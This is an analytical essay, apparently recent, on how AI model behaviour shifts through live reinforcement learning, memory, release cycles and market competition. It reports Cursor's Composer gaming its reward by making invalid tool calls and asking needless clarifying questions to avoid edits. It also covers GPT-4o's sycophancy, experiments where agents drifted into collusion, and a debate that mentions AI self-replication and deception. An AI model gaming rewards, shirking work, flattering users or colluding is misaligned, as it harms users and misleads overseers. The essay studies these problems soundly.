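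In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were an early sign of trouble, but a thumbs-up from the same people would have counted in the model's favour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from individual cases how much of this the flattery caused, but they show why even a few months of flattery could matter.

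OpenAI responded by adding a check for sycophancy to its pre-release tests. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates and give feedback before release.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has since extended its approach from Tab to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported that the company could ship an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs automatic evaluations to check for significant regressions and deploys the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle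 they describe has no hands-on trial like the one in which OpenAI's testers became worried, and five hours would leave little time for one.

A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles these gains took, so the gain per cycle can't be calculated. Small changes could still add up quickly, because Cursor can ship about 34 checkpoints a week at its fastest pace. If each checkpoint spread a habit to another 0.5% of responses, the habit would reach an additional 17% of responses within a week.

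Two of Composer's habits show how a model can exploit this loop. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples do not change the weights directly, but training makes valid attempts that fail less likely, which makes the alternatives more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how anyone noticed it.

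The other habit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Any one of these questions might look sensible, since a programmer with an ambiguous request would welcome it. Across many conversations, though, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, and the editing rate stabilised. Tab's reward also favours silence over a suggestion that will probably fail. This is the intended behaviour for Tab, but an agent whose job is to write the code can avoid work in the same way.

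### Whether live users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores data. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulated task, cheating produces a higher score. Live users want to get their work done, so they object when the model cheats, and their objections alert developers to the problem.

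The broken tool calls only partly support this. A programmer would probably notice that the task was still undone, but Cursor's system discarded the examples that recorded the failure. Users' complaints can restrain a model only if they affect the reward or reach someone who can change it. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, which no individual user could see. Simulated training also has more safeguards than the comparison implies, since Cursor used monitoring agents to catch Composer 2.5's reward hacks in simulated tasks.

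Another advantage of live training is that developers see the same behaviour that users get. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward there. A model training on real work has no simulation to recognise.

The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In the GPT-4o update, people rated flattering answers highly and came back more often, so the reward and the A/B test both favoured flattery. Live use exposed the problem within days because outspoken users complained in public. If OpenAI had been retraining every five hours on thumbs-up data alone, the next checkpoint could well have been even more flattering, despite those complaints.

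Timing also limits the protection. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. If the code contains a security flaw that nobody discovers for a month, the edit stays in place and can count as a success. The reward also leaves out people who are harmed by the software but never use Cursor. The claim therefore holds best for faults that users quickly notice and dislike, such as broken code or unfinished work. It fails for traits they enjoy and is weak for faults that take longer to appear.

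Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less. Feedback will then be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Waiting longer for feedback could also slow the training cycle. If one hour of the current five-hour cycle is spent waiting for users, a six-hour wait would lengthen the cycle to ten hours, with everything else unchanged. Cursor could keep updating the model as often by training on responses to older checkpoints, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this increases the chance of over-optimisation.

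### How widely firms train on live use

When Jain described Tab's training in 2025, most other language model developers used fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months. *RL in Real Life*, a survey of the field by the investment firm Greylock, names Cursor and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, as early adopters of live training on accepted suggestions. Code suits the method because users constantly accept or reject suggestions and the developer can record each decision.

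Other companies now sell the method as a service. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports on Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that recently raised $45 million. A client takes an open model, connects Trajectory's platform to its own applications and collects data on the model's performance. The platform then uses the data to retrain the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Trajectory's founders compare this to self-improving AI but say people stay in control of training. If such services spread, a disposition could change separately in each client's copy, and a test of the original open model would not detect it. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

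Still, continuous training is far from standard. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a range from a single round of training on past records, through daily rounds, to a system that learns from one request before it serves the next. Many companies remain at the first stage, while others are starting to update models already serving customers. Frequent releases are weak evidence of live training. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to xAI's chatbot Grok and asked users for feedback. But weekly upgrades could consist of new instructions or ordinary training.

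Researchers are already building faster update loops. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a Princeton University system that answers one request while a second model scores the previous answer and a separate program updates the weights. The system treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, and it can also learn what to change from a remark such as "You should have checked the file first." *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead describes training in rounds, with each updated model used to gather material from users for the next. *Position* (2026) argues that any deployed system that still receives a reward signal should keep learning, because conditions change after release. This is reasonable if the reward measures the right thing, but if it doesn't, continuous learning would keep strengthening the error.

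### Changes that need no retraining

The fastest repair in the GPT-4o case was a new system prompt, but instructions can do damage just as quickly. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X. xAI blamed an update to surrounding code that had brought back discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs* reports that xAI said the fault was unrelated to the core language model.

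xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt a few days earlier. PolitiFact notes that the new text told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. An outsider cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes, and xAI's explanation covers only the later one. Either way, a few lines of text had a large effect with no training run in which a test could have caught it.

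Memory can change a chatbot's behaviour without any action by the developer. A chatbot with memory carries material from earlier conversations into new ones, so its treatment of one user can drift while the model stays the same for everyone else. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not remove this material, because it is stored outside the weights.

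Experiments show that such a record can shift an agent's behaviour within a few rounds. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, added an agent's past decisions and their rewards to its next prompt, without changing its weights or original instructions. In one experiment, the agent could solve mathematics problems by running code, which subtracted 0.7 from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because running code subtracts 0.5 more than reasoning alone, it raises the expected reward on a hard problem if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5/5). On an easy problem the increase would have to be more than about 42 points (0.5/1.2), so an agent usually does better by reasoning alone.

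The agents worked on easy problems in each round, and Han and colleagues then tested them on hard ones. A 4-billion-weight model that they had trained to use the tool used it on 57.3% of hard problems at the start but only 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The same model without that training went from 45.2% tool use to 24.8%, but its accuracy dropped by less than five points. Tool use by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 58.6% to 47.1%.

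Han and colleagues interpret this as agents giving up their alignment for self-interested strategies. A simpler explanation that fits this experiment is that the agents applied a habit that worked on easy problems to hard ones, where it may even have reduced their reward. Under either explanation, the result would be much the same for a user who needs the right answer.

Habits also spread between agents. In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done and earned. A colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while abstainers' capital stayed the same. Colluding in a given round therefore had a positive expected return if the chance of success was above 50%. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to collude, even among models trained against collusion.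 In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures drove collusion down, often almost to zero.

This drift isn't inevitable. In a bargaining game, a model trained to keep to its assigned role did so fairly reliably over six rounds, while models without that training broke their roles more and more often. All these tests used artificial tasks, and most of the models were small, so they give little basis for estimating how fast products drift. But a round requires only a few completed tasks and no training, so an agent in constant use could get through several in an hour.

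Deleting the history would undo the drift in these experiments, because the weights never changed. The drift would be harder to undo if an agent also rewrote its own standing instructions, since those changes could preserve it after the history was deleted. A developer who tests a fresh copy of the model would see neither problem, so the test has to include the history and instructions the agent has built up in use.

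## What carries over from one model release to the next

Restoring an earlier checkpoint or deleting an agent's history changes the behaviour of one deployed model. The developer will usually replace that model within months, but its faults can persist because developers build new models partly out of old ones and customers sometimes insist on keeping the old model.

### The release cycle

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index and records which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

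The lead often passed between models from the same firm. For example, three OpenAI models, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, took the lead one after another between June and October 2025. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a new lead, even if it is within the margin of error, and notes that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several leads.

The gaps between one developer's successive models are a better guide to how often it can correct or copy a fault. They can be worked out from the release dates in Epoch AI's data:

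| Model | Release date | Weeks since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 10 |
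| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 6 |

The average gap is about nine weeks for OpenAI and 11 for Anthropic. (The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.) Later releases kept a similar pace. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*), 11 weeks after GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Fable 5.1 came out between them, so the gap again averaged 11 weeks.

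When a developer releases a model under a new name, it may have pretrained a new base model, the network from which post-training starts, or it may have kept the old base and changed only the post-training. OpenAI explained after the sycophancy episode that each of the five major GPT-4o updates involved new post-training. A base can also stay in use after the model people associate with it is retired. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the voice and image features, which are different models but use a similar base, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

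The difference matters because new post-training on an old base may only suppress a tendency that the base already has. A new base avoids that problem, but outsiders often can't tell whether a release has one, and the version number isn't enough to show it. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train GPT-5, and marks the estimate as speculative, but gives none for the later GPT-5 models in the table. GPT-5.2 could have a new base even though it came out only four weeks after GPT-5.1, because a developer can work on several models at once.

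### Habits that pass through training data

A fault can also reach a model with a new base if the developer reuses training material. OpenAI begins post-training by teaching a model to imitate ideal responses, some of which existing models wrote, so an older model's habit can appear in the new model's examples of good behaviour. Distillation also relies on imitation, because it trains one model, often a smaller one, to reproduce another's outputs. Reward models can carry faults too. One that overrates flattery will do so for every new model the developer trains with it.

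The best-documented example is a trivial habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not look alarming.

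The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so OpenAI investigated again. It found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that the reward signal for Nerdy favoured metaphors with creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

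OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the two words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This suggests a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model shows the habit more often, and its answers then become examples for further training.

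Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March reduced GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

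This investigation, which the developer carried out itself, shows a habit outlasting several releases even though staff knew about it. It doesn't separate the effects of the reward from those of the reused examples. Other faults would probably be harder to trace. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but no single word identifies an answer that praises a weak cover letter or agrees too readily.

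### Traits with no visible trace in the data

Filtering may fail altogether if the data contains no recognisable sign of the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only responses made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of these. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

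The effect depended heavily on the training method. The researchers trained an adapter by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W₀ is a table of the original weights with m rows and n columns, the table with the adapter added is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α scales the change. The rank, r, limits how complex the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a rank of 8 requires learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

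In one test, a model from the Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals in Nief and colleagues' main comparison, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% had the same prompt in training and testing, and its rate dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt for the test.

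Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on LoRA settings and context. This is reassuring for a developer that trains all of a new model's weights, but it doesn't rule out the effect in commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model. Dependence on a prompt also offers little protection if a product uses the same system prompt in training and in every conversation. Users would then see the trait, while a tester who used a different prompt could miss it.

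The student models in these experiments learned from teacher models of the same kind, so the results are more relevant to successive versions of one developer's model than to models from different companies.

A new base model can also learn about earlier models from the web, where people post chatbots' answers and discuss their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's training material runs to June 2026, according to the technology site TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so it could include public reactions to more than a year of Claude 4 models. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that the choice of pretraining material can have lasting effects on alignment, which makes this route plausible. However, the experiment did not measure how much a commercial model learns from text about its predecessors.

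### Choosing among candidate versions

Developers choose which version to release, and each choice favours some dispositions over others. At the time of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. A somewhat more deceptive candidate could therefore still be chosen for release because of its other scores.

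Retraining models that fail a test, instead of discarding them, can leave more faulty models among those that pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 candidates have a serious fault and a test catches 8 of them. If the developer discards those 8, only 2 of the remaining 92 are faulty. If it instead retrains the 8 until they pass, and this removes the fault from 4 but only hides it from the test in the other 4, all 100 candidates pass but 6 are faulty.

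A small bias in selection matters more when each release builds on the last. In the earlier example of five versions with different levels of flattery, choosing the winner of an A/B test raised flattery by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If every release started afresh, the fifth winner should be no more flattering than the first. If each started from the previous winner, and the new candidates varied around it as much as before, five releases would add 2.9 standard deviations, which would take less than a year at nine weeks per release.

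*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* describes a simulation of selection over many generations. Each model has a set of "beliefs". A belief has a true value, v, for the good or harm it does, and an alignment signal, a, for how good it makes the model look in a test. The correlation between them, ρ, represents how well the test measures what matters. A belief counts as deceptive if it is harmful but scores well, whether or not anything intends to deceive. In the simplest version, v and a follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

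1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1.

Models with better test scores have more descendants. The chance that a model with score F becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent at β = 1, and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

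With a fixed test and exact copying, the outcome depended mostly on the quality of the test (ρ). Deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to an average of 34.7% at ρ = 0 and disappeared at ρ = 1. Stronger selection (higher β) mainly made the population settle sooner, and at β = 15 it settled almost at once. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all values of β.

The next versions drew beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive group. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final total. Not all of that difference was growth, because some beliefs from the neutral group also counted as deceptive from the start.

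Random changes between generations, which represent new data or training methods, gave selection more variation to act on. At β = 15, they raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With these changes, strong selection produced much higher test scores than weak selection but slightly lower true value (−0.083 versus −0.058).

Changing the test did not help by itself. When evaluators kept adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs and dropping redundant ones, average true value fell by 0.060 compared with the baseline. In another scenario, evaluators became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, which cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. The best results came from combining new questions, better detection and random changes, which cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant loss in test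 scores. The simulation didn't include pairs of these measures, so it can't show whether all three were necessary.

The simulation also assumes that beliefs act independently, that all evaluators judge alike, and that evaluators can improve their detection. A generation has no fixed length, so the results cannot be converted into weeks or model releases. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a population reaches a bad outcome sooner when a developer selects more strongly on a poor test.

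### When customers keep an old model

Customers may want a model back after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint in a question session with the OpenAI team. On 8 August, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By 12 August it was back for paying users generally, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

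Many of the complaints were about disposition. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributed the backlash to GPT-5's colder persona. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, while others needed time to move creative work to the new model. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who chose it also got back some of the flattery that GPT-5 had reduced.

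VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Customers had extended its life in ChatGPT by about six months. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. At the time of the announcement, software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

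By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. This may understate the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back for paying users and doesn't say whether the 0.1% is a share of those users or of all users. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to more controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Customers can therefore preserve a disposition by asking for it in the next model, even if the old model isn't kept. The complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone could be a sign that OpenAI went too far in responding to that feedback, although the company doesn't make that connection.

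Most models have fewer defenders than GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 17 weeks after its release, and moved existing conversations to newer models. But GPT-4.5, like GPT-4o, stayed available after being listed for retirement in August 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced GPT-4.5's retirement again on 28 May 2026.

### Correcting or copying faults at a release

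In a new release, a developer can try to remove a fault without losing useful abilities, which can happen in a rollback. The developer also knows what went wrong with the previous model and can test for it before launch.

This works only if the developer changes the shared data or reward before training the next model. Suppose that releases come every G weeks, that a model's training starts L weeks before its release, and that the developer needs N weeks after the first faulty release to find the cause. The k-th later model comes out in week kG and starts training in week kG − L. It inherits the fault if that is before week N, which means

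k < (N + L)/G.

This assumes that the developer fixes the cause immediately but doesn't restart training runs already under way. In the goblin case, N was at least 16 weeks, the time from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. With nine weeks between releases and an assumed L of 12 weeks, (16 + 12)/9 is about 3.1, so three later models inherit the fault. If the developer finds the cause in four weeks, only one later model inherits it.

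More frequent releases create more faulty models but can bring a clean one sooner. With N and L unchanged, a nine-week release schedule produces the first clean model in week 36, after three faulty successors. A four-week schedule produces it in week 28, after six. The faster schedule is better for people who always use the latest model, because they spend eight fewer weeks with the fault.

A fault in a model is worse if many customers stay on the model they first adopted, since more of the models in use will then have it. Businesses often have good reason to stay, because a new model may break software they built around the old one. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. If a new model comes out every eleven weeks, four could arrive before then, and a customer who stayed with Fable 5.2 would get none of their corrections.

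## Whether competition among firms selects dispositions, and how fast

Customers keep an old model's dispositions in use when they stay with it, and spread those of another company's model when they switch to it. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether such choices amount to natural selection, and whether selection would make AI systems dangerous. Most of the debate is about systems that put their own survival ahead of people's interests. But competition could also spread flattery or careless work, even if no firm goes out of business, because firms can copy whatever seems to win customers.

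### The argument from natural selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more copies than others (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires genes, so products can meet them too. Chatbots differ in how much they flatter, each firm builds its next chatbot from its last, and customers' choices determine which firms grow.

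Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). There are many AI systems, they differ in how well they compete, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, so he expects advanced AI systems to become selfish. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) defines selfishness as behaviour that increases an individual's propagation at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. A chatbot that encouraged lonely people to depend on it would count as selfish in this sense if doing so kept it in use, even without any wish to survive.

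*AI and Evolution*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that as AI systems become faster and more reliable than people, businesses that hand more work to them will do better than those that hold back. Cautious businesses then have to follow or fall behind, so this can happen even if nobody wants it.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which some processes are closer than others to textbook natural selection. In the textbook case, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents, and variation comes mostly from small, undirected changes. AI firms, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, so a feature can pass from one line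 of models to another. Engineers also make large changes whose effects they can partly predict. The more foresight they use, the less reason there is to expect the same results as from blind evolution.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. According to a short version of the case on the website Human Progress, people have domesticated an animal if they control its reproduction. Dog breeders killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked people, so dogs became gentle despite generations of intense selection. Developers, customers and regulators likewise want AI systems that are helpful and obedient. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, or "went feral".

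The comparison weakens the case for expecting ruthless AI systems, because human choice makes selfishness less likely. But selecting for an appealing trait can also produce a harmful one. People who bred dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers who choose a chatbot because it is pleasant may similarly get one that agrees with them when they are wrong.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

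In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* examines some of Müller and colleagues' examples. Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem that has produced parasites and even parasites of parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It repeatedly picks a coding agent, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are gradually moving towards an ecosystem.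 Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

Boudry condensed this essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which the journal published in July with a reply. One disagreement is about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and that selection happens at several stages. A firm may select for docility, then a platform for engagement, and then an attacker for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that having breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same direction.

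Boudry's answer works best when customers want different things. If most people prefer to hear that they are right, thousands of independent choices will still favour flattery. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful traits, and compares this with tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes the harm to human motives such as profit rather than to blind evolution. This distinction matters for deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't change how an addictive chatbot affects its users.

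The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes code and runs commands has many more ways to get around its supervisors.

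Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

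In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia. He also objects that this kind of precaution does not account for the benefits people lose when they delay a technology. He argues that a language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, whereas a moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread.

The claim about deception is too strong. If a misleading answer earns a high rating, training can make such answers more likely, and the answers may later become training examples for the next model, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's goblins. Boudry argues more convincingly in an earlier essay that deception is a disadvantage because developers retrain models when they find it, but this doesn't apply to deception they miss.

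Both sides support strict controls on self-replicating agents, and Boudry would ban their release. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only the model, for its capacity to evolve.

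Boudry expects a desire for dominance to arise only if someone programs it or after thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, because AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned and can improve by design. Boudry and Friederich cite deliberate design as a reason to call the process less Darwinian. The disagreement about speed is partly a matter of emphasis, and all of them could be right, since design speeds up change and also gives people more control over its direction.

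Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao take another position in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. If they are right, developers cannot remove the danger simply by breeding AI systems to be docile. The argument over selfishness would then have distracted from the simpler problem that competition can spread any trait that helps a product succeed.

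### Market selection and adaptation

Competition can work through market selection, in which customers move between firms, and through adaptation, in which firms change what they train for to keep their customers. The Price equation, published by the population geneticist George Price in 1970, separates the two effects.

Let zᵢ be the strength of a trait in firm i's model, such as the share of weak cover letters it praises. Let wᵢ be the factor by which the firm's number of users grows over some period, and Δzᵢ the change in its model's trait over the same period. Averages give each firm a weight equal to its share of users at the start. If w̄ is the average growth factor, the change in the average trait is

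Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster, so the first term measures market selection. The second term measures change within firms. It gives more weight to firms that grow, because more people use their models by the end of the period.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. If firm i starts with share qᵢ of users, it ends with qᵢwᵢ/w̄, and the new average is the sum of (qᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all firms. The part containing Δzᵢ is the second term. Subtracting the old average, z̄, from the rest leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z.

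Suppose two firms have equal numbers of users. One firm's model has a trait value of 0.2 and its user numbers grow by a factor of 1.5, while the other's has a trait value of 0.6 and its user numbers grow by a factor of 2.0. The average trait value starts at 0.40, and the average growth factor is 1.75. The covariance between trait value and growth factor is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, so market selection adds 0.05/1.75, or about 0.029, which raises the average trait value to about 0.43. If each firm also raises its own model's trait value by 0.1, this adaptation adds 3.5 times as much as selection does, and the average rises to about 0.53.

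If the same growth factors continued, market selection would take about four such periods to add 0.1. It could never raise the average above 0.6, because it only moves users between existing models. Adaptation can produce a model more flattering than any now on sale. It can also stop market selection, because if both firms train their models to a value of 0.6, customers have no more flattering model to switch to.

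Firms can adapt quickly even when few customers switch suppliers. A disappointing survey or a rival's success may be enough for a firm to change the reward signal for its next model. New models arrive every two or three months, and Cursor can update its coding agent within hours. Large companies often keep their software suppliers for years, so they could switch much more slowly than the models change. The risk of losing these customers can still affect what a supplier trains its models to do.

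The Price equation describes change without explaining its causes. If a firm with a flattering chatbot grows because it cut its price, the covariance is the same as if users had come for the flattery. The second term also includes changes unrelated to competition, such as a training accident. Experiments can separate these causes.

### Selection without learning

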